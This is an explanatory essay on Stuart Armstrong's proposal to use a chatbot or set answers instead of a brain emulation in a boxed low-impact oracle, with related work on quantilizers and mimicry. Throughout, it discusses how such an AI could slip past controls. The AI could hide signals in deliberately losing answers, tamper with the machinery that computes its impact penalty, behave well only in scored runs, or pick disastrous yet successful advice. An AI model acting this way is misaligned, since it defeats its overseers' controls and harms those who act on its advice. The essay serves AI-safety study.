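# Stuart Armstrong's Proposal to Use Chatbots or Set Answers Instead of Brain Emulations

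## The problem and the 2015 post

In *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) proposed a simpler way to get useful advice from an AI whose goals push it to leave almost no trace on the world. An earlier version of the scheme placed the AI in a closed box with a whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer simulation of a particular human brain detailed enough to think as that person would. A sensible message from the box could then have come from the WBE instead of the AI. Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, saw that a chatbot could serve the same purpose, as could a random pick from a fixed list or a set of answers submitted by internet users. The post, published on 9 October 2015, is about a page long and assumes knowledge of a good deal of earlier work.

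### Why an answer can do harm

The AI in this scheme is an oracle, an AI whose only action is to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable challenges, even though an oracle looks like a cautious choice for a system that may become far more intelligent than its makers, since it doesn't move money or build anything.

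Much of the difficulty lies with the people who read the answers. Somebody who asks which shares to buy, and then buys them, has carried out the AI's plan. If the AI is much better at finance than the reader, the reader has no good way to tell whether the plan does anything besides make a profit. *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015) is a catalogue of proposals that Armstrong began in March of that year. It lists the stock objections to any scheme for controlling AI, including that humans "can be manipulated, hacked, or seduced". The worst case he had in mind was a message with hidden code that starts a process of remaking the universe to suit the AI's goal.

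### The penalty for impact

Reduced-impact AI (also low-impact AI) is an attempt to make a powerful system safe without first writing down everything it must not do. That list is hard to finish. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that the goal of curing a woman's cancer is compatible with killing her and destroying every cell in her body, and each clause that rules out one such outcome leaves others open. They score the AI on a formula that penalises disturbance in general:

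U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary goal, such as curing the cancer or giving good financial advice. R is the penalty, which measures how far the world with the AI running differs from the world without it, and μ is the penalty's weight. The designers give u an upper bound that the AI can easily get close to, while R is unbounded. If u runs from 0 to 1 and a modest plan already scores 0.99, seizing the stock exchange could add at most 0.01 to u but would add a great deal to R.

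R compares two worlds, so there has to be some chance that the AI never starts. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and turns the AI on, and ¬X is the event that it is blocked and the AI stays off. X can be almost certain, so the designers can still expect to use the AI. The comparison still works because it is between the world *given* X and the world *given* ¬X, and a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is.

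The AI also sits in a box, whose only purpose is to hide from people whether the AI is running. If people knew, they would behave differently, and the two worlds would diverge before the AI had decided anything. Most proposals for boxing an AI aim to keep it from getting out, but here the penalty is supposed to prevent that.

R is hard to define because every event shifts some atoms, and chaotic processes such as the weather magnify the shifts, so the two worlds always differ in detail. One candidate definition ignores most of that detail by describing each world by a very long list of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions more. If V stands for one complete set of readings, R is the largest gap between P(V|X) and P(V|¬X) over all possible sets. The hope is that an AI that took over the world would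 disturb some of these readings in the process.

In his 2015 posts, Armstrong generally used a different test, asking whether a much more capable future AI could detect that this one had ever existed. Armstrong and Levinstein compare this to a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record survives. If nobody today can tell whether such a person lived, their impact was low. Neither definition has settled the matter. In *Low-impact agency*, a 2023 review of the field, Naiff and Goel still call the formalisation of low impact elusive.

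### Silence, or an unrestricted message

Suppose someone asks an AI of this kind for an investment plan, and it works out an excellent one. If the AI had been off, the box would have produced nothing, so a coherent message is close to proof that the AI was on, and anyone who sees it can tell X from ¬X at once. Armstrong and Levinstein also note that the mere fact that the AI did something might affect later AI development, economic policy, and even philosophy. Answering therefore brings a large penalty, and the AI scores better by saying nothing.

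Turning down μ until the AI speaks is a poor remedy because nobody knows the right value. The designers might lower it through a million steps in which the AI does nothing, then skip the useful range on the next step and get dangerous behaviour. There may be no useful range if every visible action has large effects.

The other obvious repair is to exempt the AI's message, O, from the penalty. The designers install a device that sends random messages when the AI is off, so that O is possible under ¬X, and then compare the world given X and O with the world given ¬X and O. The AI can now communicate without penalty, and is still penalized for anything else it does, such as breaking out of the box. But O has the same consequences whether the AI or the device sends it. If O leads its readers to ruin, it does so in both worlds, so R imposes no penalty, and the AI can exert all its influence through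 its messages.

Armstrong's third trick avoids the exemption by dividing the work between AIs. In one example, two AIs must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each AI supplies one coordinate and measures its impact only in the worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever coordinate the AI gives, so giving the correct one counts as low impact. Both AIs therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. This works for AIs that cannot observe each other, but it is less obviously suited to financial advice.

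### The emulation in the box

On 13 July 2015 Armstrong posted *The AI, the best human advisor*, the version that the October post amends. It starts from the dilemma just described (the message gives the AI away, but an exempted message is dangerous) and deals with the two problems in turn.

For the first, Armstrong puts a whole brain emulation (WBE) in the box with the AI. If the AI sends nothing, the emulation sends a message instead. The AI turns itself off after sending, and the operators shake the box so that they cannot be sure whether the AI ever ran. They would then expect a coherent message whether or not it had. As an alternative to the emulation, Armstrong mentions a human volunteer willing to die or take amnesia pills afterwards.

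This gets the AI to speak, but its penalty is smallest when it sends the message the emulation would have sent. A strongly motivated reduced-impact AI therefore imitates the emulation as exactly as it can, and its owners get only the advice an ordinary person could have given them.

The second step gets better advice than the ordinary kind. Armstrong uses the example of a task with a yes-or-no result, making the owners ten million dollars in a year. The emulation runs on fast hardware and gets three weeks, as the emulated person experiences them, to think of a plan. Armstrong supposes that it has a 0.1% chance of success, while the AI would succeed almost every time. If the owners follow the advice and succeed, that alone raises the odds that the AI wrote it about a thousandfold, which would count heavily against the AI under the ordinary penalty.

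Armstrong therefore excludes the fact that the owners became rich from the penalty. Given that they did, the penalty now measures how much further evidence the rest of the universe provides, fifty years on, that the AI was on. The AI isn't penalized for making them rich, since that happens in both of the worlds being compared, but everything else still counts.

This differs from exempting the message. If the designers held the message fixed, the effects of a catastrophic message would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. Here they hold the *success* fixed, so the message on the other side is whatever a lucky emulation would have written. A sensible person with three weeks to think, and instructions to avoid anything crazy, is almost certain not to write something that fills the universe with self-replicating machines. The world in which the emulation got lucky is therefore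 a fairly normal world with some newly rich people in it, and the AI has to produce a world that resembles it. It does this best by finding a message that works and that the emulation could have sent. Armstrong hoped that such AIs would always give the best advice a human could ever give.

He attached two limits. The goal should not be too extreme, because a very large intended effect gives the AI room to hide other effects inside it. The probability of success without the AI should also be above roughly 1 in 10,000, because "odd events start happening" when the probability gets too small. This worry is reasonable because if an emulation had a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding, a good share of the worlds where it succeeded would owe that success to something bizarre, making them a bad standard for what is normal.

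The exchanges in the comments show that the arrangement's safety depends on how little the emulation can do. One reader asked why anyone should think the emulation safe, since natural intelligence is no friendlier by design than a carelessly built AI. The reply was only that an emulation is unlikely to be able to write a *single message* that starts a takeover of the universe. Another commenter warned against giving it too much computation time, and Armstrong answered that this was the reason for the three-week limit.

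The probabilities are the weak part of the proposal. *The AI, the best human advisor* also requires a message that the emulation would have sent with at least 0.01% probability. If this applies to the exact text, almost no long message could qualify, because the chance that a given person would write one particular page of prose is minute. The figure makes more sense if it applies to a kind of advice, or to the chance of success, but then someone has to estimate how often an emulated human would succeed, and there are no emulations to test. Armstrong himself saw a related problem, which is that the owners, the AI, and the hypothetical future AI that is to look for traces each have their own estimate of the chance of getting rich. He expected the scheme to work if all three estimates agreed, and left the case where they disagree for later.

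### What the October post changed

Three months later Armstrong realised that the emulation's only role was to make it credible that the AI had not written the message. The box needs an alternative source that sends the message if the AI is off, and that source must be capable of sending the sort of thing the AI would send. A generator of random letters is not good enough. Armstrong's example is the refusal of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a line no one would expect such a generator to type. With 27 symbols, the chance of getting any particular forty-character sentence is about 1 in 10^57. But many possible sources are more capable than a random letter generator and simpler than a simulated human brain.

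Armstrong's proposal changes only the stand-in for the restricted AI, using a chatbot or set answers instead of a brain emulation. The AI itself stays in the box as before, with the same penalty and the same escape clause. The title can mislead, because Armstrong was not suggesting that people build chatbots in preference to emulated minds.

Armstrong also does not discuss the counterfactual oracle, a separate design in which the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. His index of control ideas lists the October post with the July one, under "High impact from low impact, best advice". It lists the laser and related ideas under a neighbouring heading, "High impact from low impact".

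Armstrong's first replacement for the brain emulation is a chatbot with access to a huge corpus of human responses, which he thought would do well enough if the output is short. (Chatbots in 2015 were far weaker than today's.) The designers can tailor it to the question. For financial advice, they might impose a specialised vocabulary or train it on financial news. The AI then aims to be the "luckiest chatbot" instead of the best human advisor. A commenter on the July post also thought the emulation unnecessary, and suggested training the AI to mimic humans, using the plentiful supply of human writing, and scoring it on whether its output seemed to come from a human, given that it had solved the problem. In that version the AI learns from the writing directly, whereas Armstrong keeps a separate program in the box that the designers can run by itself to see what it does.

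He says this lets them calculate the odds more precisely. It also spares them the wait for a WBE, which would have been long. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out a roadmap to the technology. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) was still assessing progress through work on five commonly studied organisms, and judged that non-invasive recording methods cannot resolve individual neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported this November that scientists plan to spend five years collecting data for a model of the human brain, and that it may not be feasible.

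The second replacement needs no language. Suppose the AI is asked which of a thousand stocks will rise most over the coming year. Its possible answers are known in advance, and the alternative source is an algorithm that picks one at random. The base rate for each answer is exactly 1 in 1,000, whereas the July version relied on a guess about a simulated person.

Armstrong added the third option in an edit. Internet users submit answers to the question, and the AI selects the best one; if the AI is off, the box selects one at random. This extends the stock-list approach to questions whose possible answers nobody could write out beforehand. As with the stock list, but not the chatbot, the AI writes none of the text that people will read and can only choose among the answers it is given, which here come from strangers on the internet.

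## How to set up the chatbot or the list of answers

Armstrong's October post names the substitutes for the emulation but gives no procedure for using them. Armstrong and Levinstein give one in their paper. The designers choose an alternative source, set the probability that the AI is off, and hide whether the output came from the AI or the alternative. They then define an announcement of success, called A, condition the penalty on it, and act on whatever advice comes out of the box.

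### Choosing the alternative source

A chatbot suits questions that call for a short answer in free text. Its weakness is that nobody knows the exact base rate, P(A|¬X), which is the chance that the chatbot's advice succeeds without the AI. Today's language models can calculate the probability of any particular text, but the base rate is the sum of the probabilities of every text that would lead to success, and nobody has a list of those texts.

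The designers could estimate the chatbot's success rate by asking it about past years and checking its picks, provided it had learned nothing from text written afterwards. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 trials yield about ten successes, give or take three, so the estimate is good to within about a third. Lower rates are harder to estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that you can learn very little from n samples about a probability far below 1/n, because the count is almost always zero.

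A random pick from a fixed list removes this guesswork because the designers know its base rate exactly. But they must write down every possible answer beforehand, and the AI can't add a reason, a warning or a date to sell.

Answers from internet users fall between the two. The designers know that the box picks each of the n submissions with probability 1/n when the AI is off, but they don't know how many of the submissions would work. If two out of a thousand would, the base rate is 1 in 500. If none would, A never happens without the AI, and there is nothing to compare the AI with. The submissions also need screening for malicious schemes. If one of the two working answers is malicious, so are half of the successes without the AI, and they count as normal in the comparison.

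Armstrong and Levinstein mention other candidates, including a less intelligent artificial agent and a random selection of internet messages. Hardly any of the internet messages would recommend an investment, so they would make a poor financial adviser unless someone filtered them by subject.

### Starting the AI out of sight

If the start signal gets through the noisy wire 99% of the time, the owners get a response from the alternative source in about one run in a hundred.

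Daniel Dewey pointed out a problem with this step, which Armstrong discusses in *Reduced impact AI*, an earlier post that used a random-message device in place of the AI. If the signal fails and a coherent message still appears, the best explanation is that the AI started some other way, perhaps because of a cosmic ray, since noise almost never produces a coherent message. The comparison world, which was meant to contain no AI, would then contain one. Armstrong addressed this by specifying that the noise itself produced the message in the comparison world.

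A capable alternative source makes this problem much smaller. Suppose the chance of a stray start is one in a billion (an invented figure). A stray start is then still far more likely than random noise producing a given forty-character sentence. But a random picker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the best of a thousand stocks, which is a million times the chance of a stray start. So if the signal fails and the pick is still the best stock, it was almost certainly luck.

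The setup has to hide whether the chatbot or the AI wrote the message, so in the same post the designers overwrite the AI's mind after an hour. The message should also leave the box at a fixed time and in a fixed format, because a chatbot might answer in two seconds and an AI in forty minutes, and the delay would reveal which one replied.

Hiding whether the AI wrote the message also helps with a problem that Armstrong and Levinstein raise in a footnote. People who learn that the signal failed are likely to try again, so the world without the AI would soon have it. If they have a plausible message and can't tell whether the AI wrote it, they have no reason to try again.

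### Defining success

Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that gives stock market advice. If its owners have multiplied their fortune by ten after a year, they announce that the AI's advice was good. This announcement is A. The owners don't know whether the AI was ever on, so their announcement doesn't depend on it.

The penalty refers to the announcement because a public statement is easier to define for a machine than "getting rich". The announcement would be a terrible goal, because an AI told to bring it about could fake it or force the owners to make it. When the AI is off, nobody in the box is doing either, so the announcement is a fair sign that the owners did get rich. The low-impact requirement is supposed to keep the world like this when the AI is on.

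### Conditioning the penalty: a thousand stocks

The designers now put A into the penalty. In the version of R that compares long lists of readings about the world, written V, this gives

R = max over V of |P(V|X, A) − P(V|¬X, A)|

For the list of a thousand stocks, let A be the announcement that the recommended stock beat all the others over the year. The base rate P(A|¬X) is 1/1000. If the AI picks the winner 40% of the time, A is 0.4/0.001 = 400 times as likely with the AI on as with it off. Someone who started with odds of 99 to 1 that the AI was on would move to 39,600 to 1 on hearing that the pick had won.

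This would not work under the ordinary penalty. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is how many randomly sampled facts about the future an observer would need to reach evidence of ten to one. Here a single fact provides evidence of four hundred to one, so an AI that gave the penalty R enough weight would do best to pick at random.

Conditioning on A removes exactly this piece of evidence. For any readings V that include the announcement,

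P(V|X) / P(V|¬X) = [P(A|X) / P(A|¬X)] × [P(V|X, A) / P(V|¬X, A)]

The first bracket is the 400. The conditioned penalty depends only on the second bracket, which covers everything else the AI might have changed.

This also removes a reason for the AI to undo its own good work. Naiff and Goel describe an offsetting problem for penalties that compare the actual world with one where the AI never acted. The AI can lower such a penalty by reversing an effect it has already had, even if the reversal does harm. *Low impact*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep annual death statistics unchanged. Similarly, an AI could make its owners rich and then ruin them. If the penalty conditions on A, the owners are newly rich in the comparison world too, so ruining them would make the two worlds less alike.

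Armstrong and Levinstein condition only on success, but in this example the AI's pick loses 60% of the time. Read literally, their rule doesn't apply the penalty to the worlds where it loses. The designers could fix this by also comparing failures with failures, using the same formula with "no announcement" in place of A.

After that, the owners buy the stock. They should decide beforehand how much to invest and by what rules, then stick to that plan whatever the message looks like. If they invested more when they suspected the AI wrote the message, they would create a difference between the two worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes luck the owners might have had anyway much more probable.

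### What the AI can still choose

With a list, the AI has almost nothing left to decide once A has happened. Only one stock wins the year, so a winning pick is the same name whether the AI or the random picker sent it. The owners read the same words and do the same things in both cases.

The AI and the random picker still differ in when they succeed. An AI that is better at judging mining firms than drug companies will succeed more often in years when a mining firm comes top, whereas the random picker's successes follow no such pattern. This difference is slight, and it would be hard to do much harm with it. The AI could also fail on purpose and use one of the 999 losing names as a signal to somebody, which is another reason to apply the penalty to failures.

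A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested limiting the output to the minimum bandwidth the problem needs, so that no bits are left over to carry a second message. One name chosen from a thousand carries about ten bits, while a page of free text can carry thousands.

A chatbot could write many texts that would make its readers rich. One might recommend a dull company that happens to boom. Another might set out an elaborate scheme that pays off because it bankrupts half the market. Both satisfy A, and the AI can choose between them and choose the wording. If users submit the answers instead, the AI has fewer options, because it can choose only among the submitted answers that would work.

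### How much harm a lucky message can carry

Neither the post nor the paper puts a number on this danger, but a simple bound follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let H be the event that the advice causes some serious harm, and let ε be the probability of H when the alternative source writes the advice. Then

P(H|A, ¬X) = P(H and A|¬X) / P(A|¬X) ≤ ε / P(A|¬X)

because harm and success together can't be more likely than harm alone. In words, looking only at the successes can multiply the risk by at most one over the base rate.

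Suppose ε is 1 in 10 million. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, at most 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's successes are harmful. With a base rate of 1 in a million, the limit rises to 1 in 10, which is too high to be reassuring. It is easy to choose a task with a base rate that low by accident. For example, someone picking at random has a 1 in a million chance of finding the best of a thousand stocks two years in a row. In July, Armstrong suggested a minimum base rate of 1 in 10,000, which gives a limit of 1 in 1,000.

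The probability of harm given A reaches the limit only if every harmful message also succeeds. If harm is independent of success, its probability stays at ε after conditioning on A. But some harms are correlated with success. A commenter on *The AI, the best human advisor* worried about advice that causes a market crash or a civil war and sets the owners up to profit from it. The same commenter thought that if the designers allowed a lower base rate of success, the advice would be better but an unwanted outcome would be more likely. The bound gives the maximum probability of such an outcome at each base rate.

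For a chatbot, the designers would also have to measure ε, and there has been some progress on this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without any tricks to get round the training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When its answers were randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

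To measure rare answers with few samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, sample from this altered copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. That is impressive, but the ε in the example above is a thousand times smaller. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so the designers would need to test the exact question they meant to ask.

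The kind of harm they measured is also much easier to recognise. A grading program can detect from the text alone that an answer helps someone write a fraudulent email, but not that a share tip will cause a crash in eight months.

Even a perfectly measured ε is of limited use, because the bound describes a *typical* lucky message. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 equally likely texts that lead to success, and one of them is disastrous. If the chatbot sends one of these at random, the risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000. But if the disastrous text best suits the AI's goal, the AI can send it every time, however rarely the chatbot would have done so. (A quantilizer avoids this by design, because it picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution.) In this setup, only R discourages the AI from singling out the disastrous text, and to do so R must register that the world after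 a disaster looks different from the world after ordinary luck.

### What can fail

Armstrong wanted to keep the goal modest because its size partly determines whether R registers the disaster. If A means that the owners have doubled their savings, the comparison world is a familiar one, and a crash stands out against it. But if A means that they own a tenth of the world's companies, something extraordinary has happened even with the AI off, and the upheavals in that world could mask those the AI causes.

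Arbital discusses a cruder rule, which exempts every further consequence of the finished task from the penalty. Suppose an AI is told to paint all cars pink. The rule rightly excuses people noticing the colour, but it would also excuse paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, since whatever the machines do next is a consequence of the painting. Conditioning on A is stricter because it excuses only the consequences that usually follow when the alternative source succeeds, and a chatbot that gets cars painted pink will nearly always have done it with ordinary paint. This protection weakens as the task grows, because a chatbot may have no ordinary way to succeed at a big enough task.

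Armstrong left disagreement over probabilities for later, and it could be severe with a chatbot. The owners might think the chatbot succeeds once in a thousand tries, while the hypothetical future AI that looks for traces puts the figure at one in a trillion. To that AI, a success with the signal blocked would look more like a stray start than like luck, and Dewey's difficulty would return. The list of stocks largely avoids this dispute. Everyone gets a base rate of 1 in 1,000, however much they disagree about the companies, as long as the picker is random, there is exactly one winner and the purchase doesn't affect the result. Answers that make themselves come true break the last condition. Disagreement is still possible over how often the AI succeeds and what the rest of the world will look like, so the list only partly solves Armstrong's problem.

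Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that many low-impact AIs could add up to a large impact, even if each one passes its own test. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, and admit that this is a patch. They observe that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

Armstrong and Levinstein's most basic worry is that the AI could alter the penalty, R. An ordinary utility function scores the state of the world, but the AI calculates R using its own machinery for estimating probabilities, so it could change R by changing that machinery. If the programmers had in effect defined the estimate as "the output of that box over there", the AI could lower R by tampering with the box. Sloppy treatment of the data going into the estimate could create the same problem. Armstrong and Levinstein aren't fully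 reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were committed to it too, because, they say, an agent whose goal is not a utility function will tend to change the goal if it can.

Armstrong returned to the subject in July 2020 with *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, which describes a robot that is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalised when its moves change how easily it could reach a red one. It gets no reward for reaching the red button. If it can block itself from moving south for a while with little loss of reward, it scores higher by doing so, because it can then walk straight to the blue button without the extra penalties. The robot restricts its future self only to reduce its penalty. The post uses a different measure of impact from the one in the stock example, but the same behaviour appears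 when the robot is compared with one that never acted.

The 2017 paper suggested that low impact might be rewritten as a proper utility function. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, a companion post from the same month, makes this seem less likely to solve the problem, since it concludes that even a utility maximiser can fail to be consistent over time in practice. The boxed adviser has one advantage over the robot because it sends a single message and then shuts down, which leaves it few later decisions to interfere with. But it still has the hour before sending the message, which may be plenty of time for a very capable AI to rewrite the part of itself that calculates R.

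## Whether imitating a chatbot keeps the advice safe

Two readers replied to Stuart Armstrong's forum post. Paul Christiano, who was then writing a series of essays on AI control, wanted to keep the idea of an AI that imitates a harmless source but drop most of the mechanisms around it. Ryan Carey preferred the version with a fixed set of answers.

### Judging the text instead of the world

Under Armstrong's penalty, an observer of the whole world must be unable to tell whether the AI ran. Christiano thought it more natural for the AI and a human each to write an answer, and for the AI to try to make the two indistinguishable to an evaluator. As far as he could see, the reduced-impact machinery served only to stop the AI from affecting the world except through its answer. He wasn't optimistic about it, and suggested a more direct method in which each run falls at random into one of five cases.

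| Case | Chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Nobody runs the AI. |
| B | 1% | The AI runs, and the operators shred its answer. |
| C | 1% | The AI and a human both write answers. An evaluator sees the AI's answer, and the operators then shred both. |
| D | 1% | The same as C, except that the evaluator sees the human's answer. |
| E | 96% | The operators use the AI's answer. |

The AI incurs one penalty if a hypothetical observer could tell A from B. No answer gets out in either case, so any difference must come from something else the AI did, such as breaking out of its computer. It incurs another penalty if the evaluator can tell C from D, meaning its answer doesn't pass as human. If both penalties are large, the AI has to write like a human and have no other detectable effect on the world. Christiano pointed out that the method doesn't require putting a human in a box, killing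 anyone, or using multiple-choice questions. It does require that the AI can't tell which case it is in, since otherwise it could behave well in the few runs that affect its score and do as it liked in the other 96%.

Neither penalty covers what happens after people act on the answer. Armstrong's penalty is supposed to register a crash caused by a share tip, but Christiano's evaluator sees only the tip, which may look ordinary. The safety of the advice then depends entirely on how closely it resembles human advice. Its quality does too, because an AI that matches a typical human answer gives advice of typical human quality.

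Carey thought a finite set of humanlike answers, from a chatbot or elsewhere, was a sensible way to constrain the AI. He suggested that it could search freely for a good solution and then pick the nearest permitted answer, as one might solve a problem using fractions and then round to whole numbers. But the permitted answer nearest to an excellent plan can still be a bad plan, so it seems better for the AI to score the permitted answers directly, as Armstrong intended. Carey called multiple choice with human-suggested options the most obvious way to avoid unhumanlike behaviour, but noted that Christiano expected a mixture of mimicry and optimisation to work better.

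*The AI That Pretends To Be Human* (Houshalter, 2016) drops both the brain emulation and the impact penalty. In this design, one AI looks for an answer with a better than 50% chance of being right and stops when it finds one. It also tries to convince a second AI, which has more computing power, that a human wrote the answer. The second AI assumes the answer is correct when it judges who wrote it, so solving a hard problem doesn't count against the first AI. This assumption serves the same purpose as conditioning on success in Armstrong's scheme.

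The second AI would need a very good idea of what people can do. One commenter asked how it could have decided, a year earlier, whether a human might have invented AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional at the board game Go. Houshalter replied that AlphaGo used no radically new methods, but a judge would have a harder time with a real breakthrough. Commenters also argued that hiding a message in free text is much easier than detecting one.

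Christiano liked the design and saw no realistic case for using the reduced-impact methods instead. But he thought there was little to gain from telling the AI to solve the problem in addition to imitating a human. If humans sometimes solve it, the designers can train the AI on their successful answers, and if humans almost never do, imitation won't produce a good answer anyway. This argument is convincing for tasks that people often get right. But for advice that works once in a thousand tries, collecting a hundred successes would mean checking the results of about 100,000 pieces of advice, and some of those results might take a year to appear.

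### When the AI can't do it the human way

Christiano's bigger concern was that machines do many tasks in inhuman ways, so imitating a human may be harder than just doing the task. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, he grants that a perfect copycat is very attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do." He then describes a robot learning to stack blocks from a human who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can knock the blocks over just as the human does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them.

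By many natural measures, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time, because the human occasionally fails but never succeeds slowly. Training the robot only on the human's successes doesn't solve this, since all of those successes are fast.

Christiano proposed a remedy in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, where the human does the task in a way the AI can copy. A companion Arbital essay, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, gives a video game example. If the AI can't learn to collect stars, the evaluator may learn that any player who collects a star is human. The human then stops collecting stars and looks for another way to score. The method only works for tasks that both can do in the same way, so it fails if the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl. Christiano thought that human demonstrators could go well beyond ordinary human ability if AI systems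 helped them.

A chatbot is easier for an advanced AI to imitate than a human is, because the AI could run the chatbot and send whatever it wrote. The difficulty is that the chatbot has many possible answers, and the AI chooses which one to match.

### Picking a lucky answer at random

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to an AI that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

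A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, D, that its designers trust. This could be the answers a chatbot would write, each with its usual probability. The quantilizer ranks the answers by how well it expects them to do, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under D. The chance that it picks any particular answer a is therefore at most

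D(a)/q

Suppose the chatbot has 200 equally likely answers, and the one with the highest score is ruinous. The chatbot alone would send it 0.5% of the time, and a maximiser would send it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 20 answers, so it sends the ruinous one 5% of the time, which is 0.5% divided by 0.1. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is similarly limited. With q = 0.1, it is at most ten times the expected cost of using D itself.

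If the score measures only whether the advice works, and q equals the base rate, the quantilizer picks at random from the chatbot's successful answers. Its chance of doing harm is then at most ε divided by the base rate, the same limit as for the lucky chatbot. Armstrong's "luckiest chatbot" has no built-in limit like this, because the AI can choose whichever successful answer suits it best.

The designers could get much of the quantilizer's protection without relying on the AI to choose at random. They could simply have the chatbot write n answers and let the AI choose one. A harmful answer can only get out if the chatbot wrote it, so if each answer has probability ε of being harmful, the risk is at most nε, however the AI chooses. For example, if the chatbot writes a harmful answer once in 10 million tries, choosing from a thousand answers carries a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. This limit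 holds only if the AI can't edit the answers or influence the sampling.

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is pessimistic about how much this way of building a quantilizer would achieve. Keeping the best of a thousand answers takes a thousand times as much computing as writing one, and gains only about ten bits of selection. The rarer the answers the quantilizer selects, the more likely they are to come from something strange, such as the language model simulating a deceptive AI that is posing as a biologist. One commenter replied that quantilizers were only meant to be safer than an unrestricted optimiser, not safer than the underlying model.

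The guarantee also weakens with repetition. Ten separate decisions with q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under D. Armstrong's adviser sends one message and shuts down, so it largely avoids this problem.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated games with misleading scores. In one of them, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward when its real task was to travel and stay up. Quantilizers did better than ordinary optimisers in all three games. They did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, where quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The mathematical limit on harm is useful, but these results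 don't suggest that quantilizing reliably improves on copying people.

### A safe human and an unsafe copy

All these limits depend on how often the source does harm by itself. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed why a chatbot trained on the writing of decent people can be more harmful than those people when an optimiser uses the chatbot as its standard of normal behaviour.

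They studied a common way of training language models, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers but penalises it for moving too far from a base model that only predicts text. The distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the base model to produce a given output, averaged over the new model's outputs. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Picking at random from a chatbot's successes gives a divergence from the chatbot of at most 6.9 nats if the chatbot succeeds 1 time in 1,000, and at most 9.2 nats at Armstrong's minimum rate of 1 in 10,000.

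A predictor trained on a limited amount of human behaviour can't rule out everything people would never do, so a careful one assigns some probability to actions that no human in its data would ever take. The optimiser can choose one of those actions and stay close to the predictor while being infinitely far from the humans by the same measure.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which combines every computable explanation of its data, giving more weight to simpler ones. Once something happens that has never happened before, some policy can earn almost the maximum possible reward while staying close to the predictor. The distance between them is limited by roughly the length of the computer code needed to describe the goal, the new event and one number, regardless of how safe the humans were or how long the policy runs. More training data helps only by making simple new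 events scarcer, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

The proof starts from the predictor's existing explanations of human behaviour. For each one, there is another that agrees with it until the new event and then switches to maximising reward. The extra code is short, so the predictor must give the second explanation a fair amount of weight, and no past observation is evidence against it.

Cohen and colleagues then looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an AI to play a teacher, while the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and those scores were the teacher's reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Over the whole conversation, the teacher could diverge from the same base model by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

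With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply gets a neutral score of 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and picked the base model over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations had a teacher who kept silent like this, so the trained model was probably much further from real people than from the model imitating them.

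A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the researchers say today's systems are too weak to show the theorem's full effect. But the silence does show that a budget about as large as the one Armstrong's conditioning uses is enough to produce odd behaviour. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget didn't make the silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more frequent. A single short message gives an optimiser less opportunity to benefit from this kind of switch.

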